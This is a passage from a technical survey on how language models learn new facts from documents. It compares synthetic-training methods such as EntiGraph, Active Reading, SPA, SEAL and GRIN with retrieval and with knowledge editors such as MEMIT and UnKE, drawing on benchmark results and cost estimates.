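The curve fits closely, but it has seven adjustable parameters, and many other smooth curves that rise and flatten would probably fit too. The researchers say that the logarithm in the middle phase isn't special. The curve is more useful as a summary of the data. It gives about 51% at 38 million tokens, so the first twelfth of the synthetic text produced roughly 70% of the gain. It levels off at 64.5%, and getting within a point of that would take about 2.4 billion tokens, five times as many as the researchers generated.

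In the toy model, synthesis can only produce what follows from the corpus. If the company's report doesn't explain why the acquisition failed, synthesis can't supply the reason. The set of everything that follows from the corpus is called its deductive closure. Deductive closure training is meant to write out the corresponding set for single facts.

But this ceiling comes from the toy model's assumption that the generator can only follow arrows that are already there. A real generator can write about D and A in either order, so it can add some of the backward pairs that the toy model leaves out, which should help with the reversal curse. It also has to work out what a path means. The report connects the finance director to the company and the company to the factory, but the generator has to infer how the finance director relates to the factory, and it can use its own knowledge to do so.

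Information theory puts the limit more carefully. Let $F$ be the facts to be learned, $S$ the source corpus, $G$ the generator and $D$ the synthetic text. Writing $I$ for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(F; D) \le I(F; S, G).$$

So the synthetic text can't contain more information about the facts than the corpus and the generator combined. The inequality limits only the amount of information, not how much easier synthesis can make that information to learn.

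### How much came from the generator?

GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B. It might have memorized the articles during its own training, added background knowledge, or made inferences that the smaller model could not. Any of these would make the experiment partly distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output.

Yang and colleagues first pointed out that the trained model scored 56.22% closed-book, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.30%. This is good evidence that the smaller model did more than copy GPT-4's memory of the articles. It does little to rule out the other possibilities, because GPT-4 had each article in its prompt when it wrote the synthetic text. With the article in its prompt, GPT-4 answers 86.09% of the questions correctly, and the synthetic text could pass on some of that understanding.

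For the thesis, the researchers labelled 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph corpus. About 53% were subjective, and the source article supported 94.4% of the others, so GPT-4 seems to have added few outside facts. But the subjective sentences were interpretation, where a stronger model can add the most, and some QuALITY questions ask for interpretation, such as what an author thinks about something.

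A more direct test in Yang's thesis used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model the same size as the one being trained, instead of GPT-4 Turbo to generate 334 million tokens. Accuracy again rose log-linearly with the same slope, but scores were lower throughout. At 334 million tokens, the trained model still beat GPT-4 Turbo's closed-book score, and EntiGraph still beat paraphrasing by the same generator.

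Because the slopes are equal, more text can make up for a weaker generator. If accuracy is $a + b\log D$ for $D$ tokens of text, a generator that lowers $a$ by $\delta$ needs $e^{\delta/b}$ times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. Over the range tested, using GPT-4 was like having several times more text from the weaker model, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. The control isn't perfect, though, because the generator was a newer Llama trained to follow instructions, while the student was an older Llama without that training.

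In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both generator and student. They tested EntiGraph, paraphrasing and a third method of writing synthetic documents, then tested them again with a 70-billion-parameter generator. The 8B model learned from documents it had written itself, but the gains began to level off. The larger generator improved results by 4.5% on average. With up to 700 million tokens, every method levelled off below the performance of retrieval.

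This agrees with the thesis that a model can learn from its own synthetic text and that a stronger generator helps somewhat. It disagrees about saturation, since the thesis reports no sign of it at 334 million tokens. The two experiments used different students, prompts and training settings, and the toy model predicts that the log-linear trend will eventually level off, so it shouldn't be extrapolated far.

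A stronger generator doesn't always help. Han and colleagues found that it made almost no difference when the synthetic text consisted of questions and answers. They also cite *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned less from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model than from text written by an 8-billion-parameter one. If distillation were the main cause of the gains, the stronger generator's text should have produced much better results.

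Research on pretraining supports the same view. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that three kinds of synthetic text improved a stronger student more than a weaker one, even though the stronger student was closer in ability to the generator and would be expected to have less to learn from it. In another chapter of his thesis, Yang rules out distillation by training the generator on the same limited corpus as the student. Adding the generator's text to the corpus gave a 3-billion-parameter model 43% of the improvement it would have got from 20 times as much real text, and a 6-billion-parameter model 58%. These experiments measured general ability, so they are only indirect evidence about learning a small set of documents.

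Generators also introduce errors. In the sample of 150 sentences, about 6% of the factual ones had no support in the article. If that rate holds for the whole corpus and sentences are of similar length, unsupported factual sentences make up roughly 12 million tokens, nine times the length of the original articles. This estimate is rough because it is based on about four unsupported sentences. Errors that vary from one text to another may do little harm, since the true facts recur much more often. But QuALITY's stories are fairly easy to read, and Yang and colleagues expect more errors with harder material such as research papers.

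A model can learn false statements that it generates during reinforcement learning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, taught six models the QuALITY articles and then used reinforcement learning to improve their answers. During this second stage, the models sometimes reached a right answer through reasoning that contained false claims. Recall of those claims rose by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 0.5 points for false claims the models had made about questions outside the training set.

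### The cost of expansion

EntiGraph produced about 350 training tokens for every token in the QuALITY corpus, and the model was trained on them twice, or about 700 tokens per original token. Training took roughly 41 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. At the same ratio, a five-page report of 3,000 tokens would become about a million tokens, and training on them twice would take about six minutes on that machine. It is unclear whether the ratio would suit a single short report, since both corpora tested were much larger.

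Generating the text can cost more than training on it. Han and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

$$C \approx 2MD + 6ND,$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters in the generator, $N$ the number in the student and $D$ the number of synthetic tokens. For 700 million tokens, a 70-billion-parameter generator and an 8-billion-parameter student, this gives about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, three quarters of them for generation. When the two models are the same size, generation takes only a quarter.

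They convert the larger total into 18.5 hours on one H100, assuming the card always runs at its maximum speed. On the same assumption, Yang and colleagues' training run would have taken about six hours on one card, but it used about 330 card-hours. The formula also covers only one pass through the text and omits the compute needed to process the source. EntiGraph sends the whole document, about 5,000 tokens for a QuALITY article, to the generator with every request.

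Processing the source text can account for most of the cost of generating synthetic text when the outputs are short. Yang and colleagues spent over $5,000 on 28 million tokens of questions and answers about the articles, because GPT-4 Turbo had to process so much input for each short output. EntiGraph's longer texts cost much less per token.

Larger students need less synthetic text. Han and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on a later recipe that mixes documents with questions and answers, and estimated how much text each would need to match retrieval:

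| Student | Synthetic tokens per source token |
|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 813 |
| 4 billion | 177 |
| 8 billion | 142 |
| 14 billion | 102 |

All four figures are extrapolations, because these runs stopped at 88 million tokens, about 50 per source token. They assume that accuracy keeps rising log-linearly until it matches retrieval. With the same recipe, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept improving up to 700 million tokens and overtook retrieval, so the assumption is reasonable for models of about that size. It is riskier for the smallest model, whose estimate lies furthest beyond the data.

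## Which training text and objective teach the most

EntiGraph generates text about pairs of entities, but a generator can also rephrase a document, write questions about it or turn it into a lesson. Experiments rank these kinds of text differently, probably because the experiments differ in the amount of text, the style of answer and the tests they use. Some newer methods also change the training objective by rewarding a model for writing text that teaches it well, or for answering correctly, instead of relying on next-token prediction alone.

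### Letting the model choose how to study

In Active Reading (Lin and colleagues, *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*), the generator first lists ways to study a document, such as putting historical events on a timeline. It then applies each strategy to the document to produce a separate text. In a task-specific version, the generator is also told what the test will be like, comes up with likely questions and chooses strategies that would help answer them.

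Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of each kind of text. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench has questions about company filings:

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, looking up facts | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
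| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| None, but document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

Active Reading outperformed synthetic questions and answers even though, in a sample of 100 questions, its texts contained the required facts slightly less often. Lin and colleagues think variety matters more than coverage, since Active Reading's texts about the same document overlapped less with each other. Some of the gain on SimpleWikiQA may also come from making half-learned facts easier to recall, because Wikipedia is in nearly every model's pretraining data.

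Recall fell when Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set. To fix this, they raised the learning rate thirtyfold and mixed in far more ordinary text. They kept the training steps on the target documents at 5,000 but cut those documents' share of training from 80% to 2.5%. Recall first dropped and then returned to its original level. At the low point, the models gave plausible wrong answers. One named Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of a 2010 award that he won in another year. Lin and colleagues don't know why the ordinary text helps, but the result suggests that replay can improve learning as well as limit forgetting.

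### Mixing questions with documents

Han and colleagues used QuALITY to compare three kinds of document (Active Reading, EntiGraph and paraphrases) with questions and answers. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote its own training text, questions and answers taught it more per token than any kind of document. But performance levelled off below retrieval with every kind of text, and the best was 4.6% behind in relative terms. Combining the three kinds of document barely helped.

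Combining documents with questions, which Han and colleagues call Synthetic Mixed Training, did help. With equal amounts of Active Reading text and questions and answers, accuracy kept rising log-linearly. It matched retrieval's 65.3% at about 350 million tokens and reached 67.0% at 700 million, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval. Ratios of 1:8, 2:7 and 8:1 did worse than 1:1.

The documents could still be more varied. Paraphrases and Active Reading tend to cover the same topics in different styles, while EntiGraph covers different topics in much the same style. In Focal Rewriting, Han and colleagues gave the generator both a study strategy and a question to focus on. For the company's report, it might write a timeline focused on why the board delayed the factory. This raised accuracy on QuALITY to 68.2%, a relative gain of 4.4% over retrieval. The benefit appeared mainly once the synthetic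 text was more than 100 times as long as the source.

They tested the full recipe on two 8-billion-parameter models and two more benchmarks. LongHealth has 400 medical documents, and this version of FinanceBench has 1,367 filings:

| Benchmark | Student | Retrieval alone | Trained, closed-book | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
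| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but some of the margins are small. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four points. Combining training with retrieval gave more convincing results, beating retrieval alone every time, by an average of 5.9 points. Han and colleagues estimate that, with this recipe, larger models need far less synthetic text to match retrieval.

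Han and colleagues hypothesize that questions mainly teach a model how to recall facts, while documents mainly teach the facts. To test this, they mixed documents about QuALITY's stories with questions about LongHealth's medical records. The model learned the stories better than it did from the story documents alone, although the medical questions had nothing to do with the stories. Questions about the stories worked better still, so questions must teach some content too.

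They also compared the gradients that each kind of text produced in a small model. Gradients from questions about stories and questions about medical records had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, while gradients from questions and documents from the same source had a similarity of at most 0.26. This fits the hypothesis, but the shared layout of the questions could also make their gradients similar. The mixing experiment has a related weakness. The synthetic answers and the test both put a short explanation before the final answer, so the medical questions may have partly taught the model how to take this kind of test.

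### Seven fixed prompts

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, tested whether a generator needs to devise strategies or extract entities. They wrote seven prompts and used them for every document. The prompts ask the generator to explain the key concepts, draw a mind map, work out the text's implications, write probing questions and answers, invent a case study, write a discussion between two readers, and explain the text as a teacher would. Each prompt supplies a seventh of the training text.

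They used 200 short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, the QuALITY articles, and 609 articles from MultiHop-RAG, whose questions combine information from several articles. These are the closed-book scores with the most text they generated:

| Training text | SQuAD, Qwen2.5 7B | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5 7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 39.3% | 60.9% | 73.2% |
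| Paraphrases | 86.9% | – | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% | 86.6% | 88.4% |

On SQuAD, SPA with about 4,000 synthetic tokens per original token almost matched the 91.4% that the model scored with the passage in its prompt. Paraphrases reached 86.9% at the same scale, so for short, simple passages the kind of text matters much less than the amount.

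SPA came first everywhere, but some of its leads are too small to mean much. When Tang and colleagues removed its seven prompts one at a time in a smaller SQuAD experiment, accuracy went up and down irregularly, from 87.7% with all seven to 85.0% with three and 88.2% with two, so differences of a point or two could be noise. SPA's narrow lead over EntiGraph on QuALITY is more impressive than it looks, because SPA used a weaker generator. EntiGraph's score comes from Yang and colleagues' original experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, while SPA used gpt-oss-120b, which Tang and colleagues found to be weaker at this task. A simple set of prompts is at least competitive with the more complicated methods.

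### Why the rankings differ

The amount of training text explains part of the disagreement, because question-answer pairs do best when there is little of it. Back and colleagues trained LoRA modules on 15 recent research papers and had another model score the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the original text with 40 question-answer pairs raised the average score from 3.2 to 5.9, with only about one and a half times as many tokens. Adding summaries, rewrites and the original text raised it to 6.8, but this mixture had nearly three times as many tokens as the question-answer pairs alone, so the gain may not come from variety. For Qwen3 8B, the same mixture raised the score only from 5.4 to 5.6.

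On QuALITY too, Yang and colleagues' question-answer pairs beat EntiGraph at about 27 million tokens, but EntiGraph reached higher scores with more text.

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) finetuned Gemini 1.5 models with LoRA on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, presented as direct questions, conversations, role play, worked reasoning or encyclopedia articles. Each format used about the same amount of text per fact. Training on direct questions gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except multi-step reasoning. It beat training on articles even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. In a separate experiment, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, and it then answered only 11% of the questions about them correctly.

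Zhao and colleagues controlled for the amount of information in the training text, so that doesn't explain why articles taught the models less. Allen-Zhu and Li's account of misleading clues may apply. One training article lists many measurements of a shrub, so the model can use earlier details to predict later ones, but a question supplies only the shrub's name and the property. Numbers were also harder to learn than other facts. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the figure, for example answering 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, even though the text grew in proportion.

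The form of the answers also matters. Han and colleagues included explanations in their synthetic answers, and a version without them did poorly. They suspect that Lin and colleagues used short answers, which would help explain why Active Reading did better in one experiment and questions did better in the other. Explanations also let the model write out the relevant facts before it answers, which the QuALITY test allowed.

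Active Reading's low score in Tang and colleagues' QuALITY experiment is harder to explain. When they trained separate models on the text from individual strategies, some strategies taught almost nothing. Missing titles may also have lowered the score. QuALITY's questions identify each story by title and author, and Han and colleagues found that leaving such details out of the training text lowered accuracy. EntiGraph's prompt includes an instruction to give the title, but the basic Active Reading prompt doesn't.

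Results also conflict on whether a stronger generator writes better questions. Back and colleagues got better results with questions from GPT-4.1 than from Llama 3.1 8B, and Tang and colleagues got 53.0% on QuALITY with questions from GPT-4 Turbo against 47.5% with gpt-oss-120b. Han and colleagues found that a stronger generator made almost no difference, but according to their appendix, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the questions in every experiment. The 70-billion-parameter model apparently wrote only the answers, so their test would miss any benefit from better questions.

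### How well a LoRA module holds documents

Back and colleagues' scores on QuALITY were much lower than Han and colleagues'. A single LoRA module on Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.4% closed-book, compared with 63.8% for retrieval and 70.2% with the full text in the prompt. Han and colleagues think low-rank updates limit how much a model can learn, but they also used far more training text. Han and colleagues cite another LoRA method that reached 59.3% on QuALITY with a Llama 8B model, while Back and colleagues got only 30.2% from what appears to be the same method. This gap suggests that the training set-up matters at least as much as the rank. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports that a LoRA module beat a keyword-search baseline in experiments with 1 to 99 documents.

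Modules with low ranks stored more per parameter, so Back and colleagues tried dividing the material among many small modules. This beat one large module of the same total size on made-up phone numbers when the right module was always selected. With research papers, a standard search system often selected the wrong module, and the advantage disappeared. Merging several modules reduced the harm from a bad selection, but each extra module diluted the others. Even when they merged only the modules needed for a question, accuracy fell steadily as the number of modules rose from one to five.

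These modules worked better alongside the source text. Qwen3 8B scored 76.3% on QuALITY with three modules merged and the full document in its prompt, compared with 72.9% with the document alone. The paper's QuALITY scores for a single module with retrieval are identical to the closed-book scores for all four models, which looks like an error.

### Rewarding text that teaches

In all these methods, a person decides what to ask the generator for. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead trained a model to write text that it could learn from. Their method, SEAL, repeats four steps:

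1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of implications, which Zweiger and colleagues call self-edits.
2. For each set, a copy of the model trains on that text with LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the set that produced the best copy, so that it becomes more likely to write similar text in future.

They ran two rounds of this with Qwen2.5 7B, using 50 SQuAD passages in each and five self-edits per passage. They then tested it on new passages, which the model learned either one at a time or 200 together:

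| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With this reward, a small model learned to write training text at least as useful to it as GPT-4.1's. But each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, so the 500 evaluations would take four to six hours if run one after another. SEAL also needs questions about its training passages. As the model learned new passages one after another, it gradually recalled less of the earlier ones.

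SEAL lost its advantage when Tang and colleagues generated much more text. It started slightly ahead of SPA, but SPA had overtaken it by the time there were 27 texts per passage. At 120 million tokens, SEAL had reached 74.2%, below even plain paraphrasing at 86.9%. Its texts had become very repetitive. They compressed to about a nineteenth of their size, while SPA's compressed to less than a quarter. The reward probably encourages this repetition because it is based on what a model learns from each text alone, so a good list of facts gets a high reward even if the model has already written a hundred lists like it.

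### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also reward the model's answers instead of the training text. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervised training ties a fact to the kind of question in which the model learned it. Its method, GRIN, therefore adds reinforcement learning after supervised training. The model first writes question-answer pairs about each sentence in a document and trains on them. It then reads the whole document and writes more varied questions, with a reference answer to each. In the last stage, it answers these questions without the document.

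That stage builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Like Li and colleagues' consolidation stage for edited facts, it favours those of the model's answers that score above their group's average. If the model doesn't know the fact, every answer may fail, and then none is better than the average. GRIN avoids this by adding the reference answer to the group. If rewards are simply 1 or 0, and $k$ of the model's $N$ answers are right, the reference answer's advantage over the average is

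$$A^* = 1 - \frac{k+1}{N+1} = \frac{N-k}{N+1}.$$

With eight answers, this is 0.89 when all of them are wrong, 0.44 when half are right and zero when all are right. The model then follows the gradient $A^* \nabla \log P(a^* \mid q)$, where $a^*$ is the reference answer to question $q$. In effect, GRIN starts as supervised training on the reference answer and shifts to the model's own answers as they improve. (The real reward also gives partial credit for format and for overlapping words.)

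Earlier methods also added outside answers to the group, but they multiplied this gradient by the student's probability for the answer divided by the probability from the model that wrote it. The gradient is therefore weakest for facts the student hasn't learned. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the model that wrote it gave it 90%, the gradient shrinks about 900-fold.

### Adding facts and replacing them

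Hou and colleagues built two benchmarks, one for facts that a model lacks and one for facts that contradict what it has already learned. The first, BLANK, has 776 real documents. Each is either a wiki page created after the training cut-off of their main model, Qwen3 4B, or a passage for which that model could answer none of the associated questions.

COUNTER has 252 documents. Qwen3 4B wrote an encyclopedia article on each subject, and these articles reflect what the model had learned, including its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro then replaced the names, dates and other details consistently. In one article, the game *Resident Evil Village* comes from Aetheris Studios instead of Capcom and is released in 2034 instead of 2021.

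Both benchmarks test recall of single facts, questions that ask for two to four facts at once, and inference. An inference question might give a person's birth year and appointment date only in the document and ask how old the person was when appointed. COUNTER also samples five answers to each single-fact question and counts how often the old fact appears in at least one of them. All figures are percentages:

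| Method | BLANK: recall | BLANK: several facts | BLANK: inference | COUNTER: recall | COUNTER: several facts | COUNTER: inference | COUNTER: old fact returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 89.9 |
| Document in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 84.1 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 |
| Retrieval | 69.5 | 11.3 | 39.3 | 70.8 | 7.3 | 37.7 | 8.9 |
| PIT | 28.5 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 22.8 | 4.6 | 20.2 | 47.0 |
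| Autonomous Learning | 43.4 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 23.8 | 1.8 | 21.1 | 37.6 |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 35.1 | 8.3 | 30.5 | 38.1 |
| GRIN, last stage supervised | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 36.4 | 0.9 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| GRIN, last stage plain GRPO | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 23.0 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 24.9 |
| GRIN, last stage LUFFY | 35.2 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 34.7 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 54.6 | 34.4 | 42.4 | 24.1 |

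PIT trains a model on questions before the documents they are about. Self-Tuning adds more varied exercises, and Autonomous Learning adds training on preferred and rejected answers. LUFFY is one of the earlier methods that shrink the gradient.

On BLANK, Self-Tuning recalled slightly more single facts than GRIN but answered less than a quarter as many inference questions correctly. The comparison within GRIN is the best evidence that the objective matters, since supervised training on the same questions did much worse. On COUNTER, the supervised methods stopped improving after about 15 passes and were still well behind GRIN after 50. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) likewise reports that learning from the model's own outputs taught new facts better than supervised finetuning. But Hou and colleagues did not compare GRIN with training on hundreds of synthetic tokens per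 source token, so their results don't show whether a better objective teaches more than adding much more text.

For the supervised methods, replacing a fact (COUNTER) was harder than adding one (BLANK). COUNTER's documents seem easier overall, because the untrained model scored higher on them with the document in its prompt. Self-Tuning's recall was 71% of that model's score on BLANK but only 42% on COUNTER, while GRIN's was 69% and 65%. The inference scores don't follow this pattern, since Self-Tuning did far better on COUNTER, but BLANK includes questions from an older benchmark that are known to be difficult.

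Replacing a fact also requires both suppressing the old answer and teaching the new one, and training can do the first without the second. After plain GRPO, the model gave the old fact on 24.9% of questions, almost as rarely as with GRIN, but it gave the new fact on only 23.0%. After training on the company's report, a model may stop naming the dismissed chief executive but still be unable to name the successor.

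Asking a question only once can also miss an old belief. A model that gives the old answer 5% of the time has about a 23% chance of giving it at least once in five attempts, which is close to GRIN's result. The same result could also mean that the model always gives the old answer to about a quarter of the questions and never to the rest. The five-answer test doesn't distinguish between these cases, which need different remedies.

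GRIN's advantage was smaller with Llama 3.2 3B. On COUNTER, it scored 42.4% on recall against 39.6% for Self-Tuning, 11.0% against 8.3% on questions about several facts, and 38.0% against 33.8% on inference. With either method, the model gave the old fact on about 27% of questions. Hou and colleagues tested only one round of learning. Both benchmarks cover only the new documents, so it is unclear how much other knowledge the model lost.

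## Giving whole documents to fact editors

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit take facts as triples, so they can't directly use prose such as a company's announcement of a new chief executive. One can either extract triples from the text and edit each one into the model, or build an editor that accepts the passage itself. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on texts between a paragraph and a page long, much shorter than the 5,000-token articles on which Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph.

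### Extracting triples first

Wu, Wang and colleagues built the DocTER benchmark from the false statements in CounterFact. For each statement, such as "The twin city of Lyon is Manila", they had ChatGPT write a press release in the style of *The Guardian*, with invented evidence. They checked every document by hand and kept 3,000 in English, averaging 370 tokens.

They then gave editors the original triple (the gold triple), triples extracted from the document, or the document itself. One extraction pipeline used standard language software to split the text into sentences, replace pronouns with names and pick out triples. The other used ChatGPT to extract them. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after editing. SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide which questions they apply to.

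| Method | Gold triple | ChatGPT's triples | Software's triples | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 96.3% | 23.6% | 19.8% | – |
| SERAC | 73.0% | 64.6% | 23.3% | – |
| In-context editing | 99.3% | 80.1% | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Full finetuning | – | – | – | 52.5% |

In-context editing was the best method with documents, but it scored 11 points lower with them than with gold triples. The gap was about ten points for two other open models and under two for ChatGPT. It was far wider on reworded prompts, where Llama 3.1 scored 87.3% with gold triples and 55.6% with documents. The unrelated text in these prompts cut the search system's accuracy at finding the right document from 89.5% to 62.1%, so much of the loss on rewordings may come from the search rather than the difficulty of reading a document.

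The finetuning result is hard to interpret because all three scores are close to chance, including 47.8% on rewordings and 53.0% on neighbouring facts. Thirty passes through the documents may have damaged the model.

### Extraction errors and editing errors

Bad extraction explains little of MEMIT's fall from 96.3% to 23.6%. For about 89% of the documents, ChatGPT's list included a close match to the gold triple. If MEMIT had edited those matches as well as it edited gold triples, it would have scored at least 85%. This estimate is rough because Wu, Wang and colleagues counted any sufficiently similar triple as a match, and MEMIT may need more exact wording. SERAC lost only about eight points with the same ChatGPT triples. Extraction was a serious problem for the software pipeline, which found a match for only 58% of the documents.

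Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, separated the two kinds of error by reading failed edits. They had ChatGPT turn CounterFact statements into encyclopedia-style paragraphs. They also built WikiUpdate, which pairs 1,067 real changes since April 2021 with summaries from Wikipedia. These are the shares of successful edits to GPT-J, with each edit made separately:

| Method | CounterFact: one triple | CounterFact: paragraph | CounterFact: extracted triples | WikiUpdate: one triple | WikiUpdate: summary | WikiUpdate: extracted triples |
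|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.0% | 17.9% | 21.2% | 91.5% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| ROME | 99.6% | – | 16.7% | 99.6% | – | 2.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.5% | – | 16.3% | 99.8% | – | 2.3% |
| In-context editing | 89.6% | 74.2% | 47.1% | 99.1% | 76.1% | 29.4% |

The researchers sampled 100 of MEMIT's failures on the CounterFact paragraphs. In 22 of them, the extracted triples were incomplete or ambiguous. In the other 78, extraction worked but the edit failed. The model gave its old answer in 19 of these cases and an irrelevant answer in 59.

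The algebra of MEMIT suggests why. A paragraph yielded about six triples on average, many of them about the same subject, and triples with the same subject have nearly the same key. If $n$ triples share the key $k$ and have target values $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with mean $\bar v$, the error that MEMIT tries to reduce is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|W'k - v_i\|^2 = n\,\|W'k - \bar v\|^2 + \text{a constant}.$$

The best output is therefore the average of all the targets. With six triples, the tested fact contributes only a sixth of that average. ROME edits one triple at a time, so each new value would replace the previous one. WikiUpdate's summaries yielded an average of 14.4 triples each, which may be one reason for the even lower scores.

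In WikiUpdate, an extracted triple can also run in the opposite direction from the test question. For example, ChatGPT extracted the triple (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom), but the test question asks for the United Kingdom's head of government. An edit changes only what the model recalls about the triple's subject, here Sunak, so even a perfect edit of that triple would fail.

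In-context editing also did worse with extracted triples than with paragraphs, even though it doesn't have to store six answers under one key. The search often returned the wrong triple from the right paragraph, such as the one giving Sunak's date of birth.

### What the triples leave out

Both benchmarks mainly test the one fact from which ChatGPT wrote the text, so they don't measure how much of the rest survives extraction. One of Wu, Pan and colleagues' paragraphs shows what can go missing. It is about Aerosvit Airlines, a Ukrainian company that it falsely places in Paris:

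| The paragraph | Extracted triples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The airline began in Paris in 1994. | (Aerosvit, was founded in, Paris) | The date |
| It has since added flights to three continents. | (Aerosvit, has expanded to include, flights to various destinations) | That the growth came later |
| Its modern aircraft and concern for safety have made it popular. | (Aerosvit, has a fleet of, modern aircraft); (Aerosvit, is committed to, safety) | Its popularity and the reason for it |

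After MEMIT edited these triples, the model answered "1992" when asked where the airline was formed, although the list included Paris.

A missing condition can do more harm than a missing date. Suppose the company's report says the board will probably cancel the factory if the successor finds it too expensive. The triple (board, will cancel, factory) leaves out both "probably" and the condition, so it presents a possibility as a decision. Even if an editor stored the triple perfectly, the model would learn a claim that isn't in the report.

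### Why a paragraph needs more than one key and value

Editing the passage directly avoids extraction, but ROME's way of storing a fact doesn't suit long text. Its key identifies only the subject, so every question about Aerosvit would retrieve the same value. That value would also have to produce a long answer. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$ to a question $q$, the search for a value $z$ would minimise

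$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P_z(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

The vector $z$ has to influence one or two tokens when the answer is "Paris", but a hundred or more when the answer is a paragraph. It is a single vector at a single position, and all of those tokens can reach it only through attention.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, responded by changing both the key and the part of the model they edit. Their method, UnKE, takes a question and the text that should answer it. It first searches for a hidden state that, at the question's last token after layer 7, makes the model write the whole text. It then trains all of layer 7, including attention, to produce that state when the model reads the question. Because the last token can draw on the whole question, two questions about the same subject don't have to share a key.

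While training the layer, UnKE penalises changes to the question's earlier tokens and to some sample texts. Without the penalty on the earlier tokens, the score for reproducing the text fell from 99.6 to 21.2. Training only the layer's MLP, and not its attention, lowered the score less, to 95.4.

### Reciting a text without knowing its facts

Deng and colleagues tested UnKE on 1,000 invented or altered passages. One of them describes Maurice Le Boucher, an organist at St. Mary's Church in his hometown. The main question asks what his profession is and why people want to hire him, and the target answer is the whole passage. Separate questions ask about details, such as where he works. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

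| Method | Similarity to the passage, same question | Similarity, reworded question | Accuracy on details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.9 | 74.5 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 88.1 | 84.6 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 99.6 | 93.1 | 42.5 |
| Passage in the prompt | 86.8 | 85.2 | 94.6 |

Deng and colleagues call the similarity measure BERTScore, although it uses a small sentence-embedding model to compare the two texts' overall meaning. UnKE's score of 99.6 means the model could reproduce the passage almost perfectly when asked the question used in the edit, but it answered fewer than half of the questions about the passage's details correctly. UnKE had taught it to respond to one question with one text, and "Where does Le Boucher work?" is a different question. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which could recite biographies but not answer questions about them, had the same weakness.

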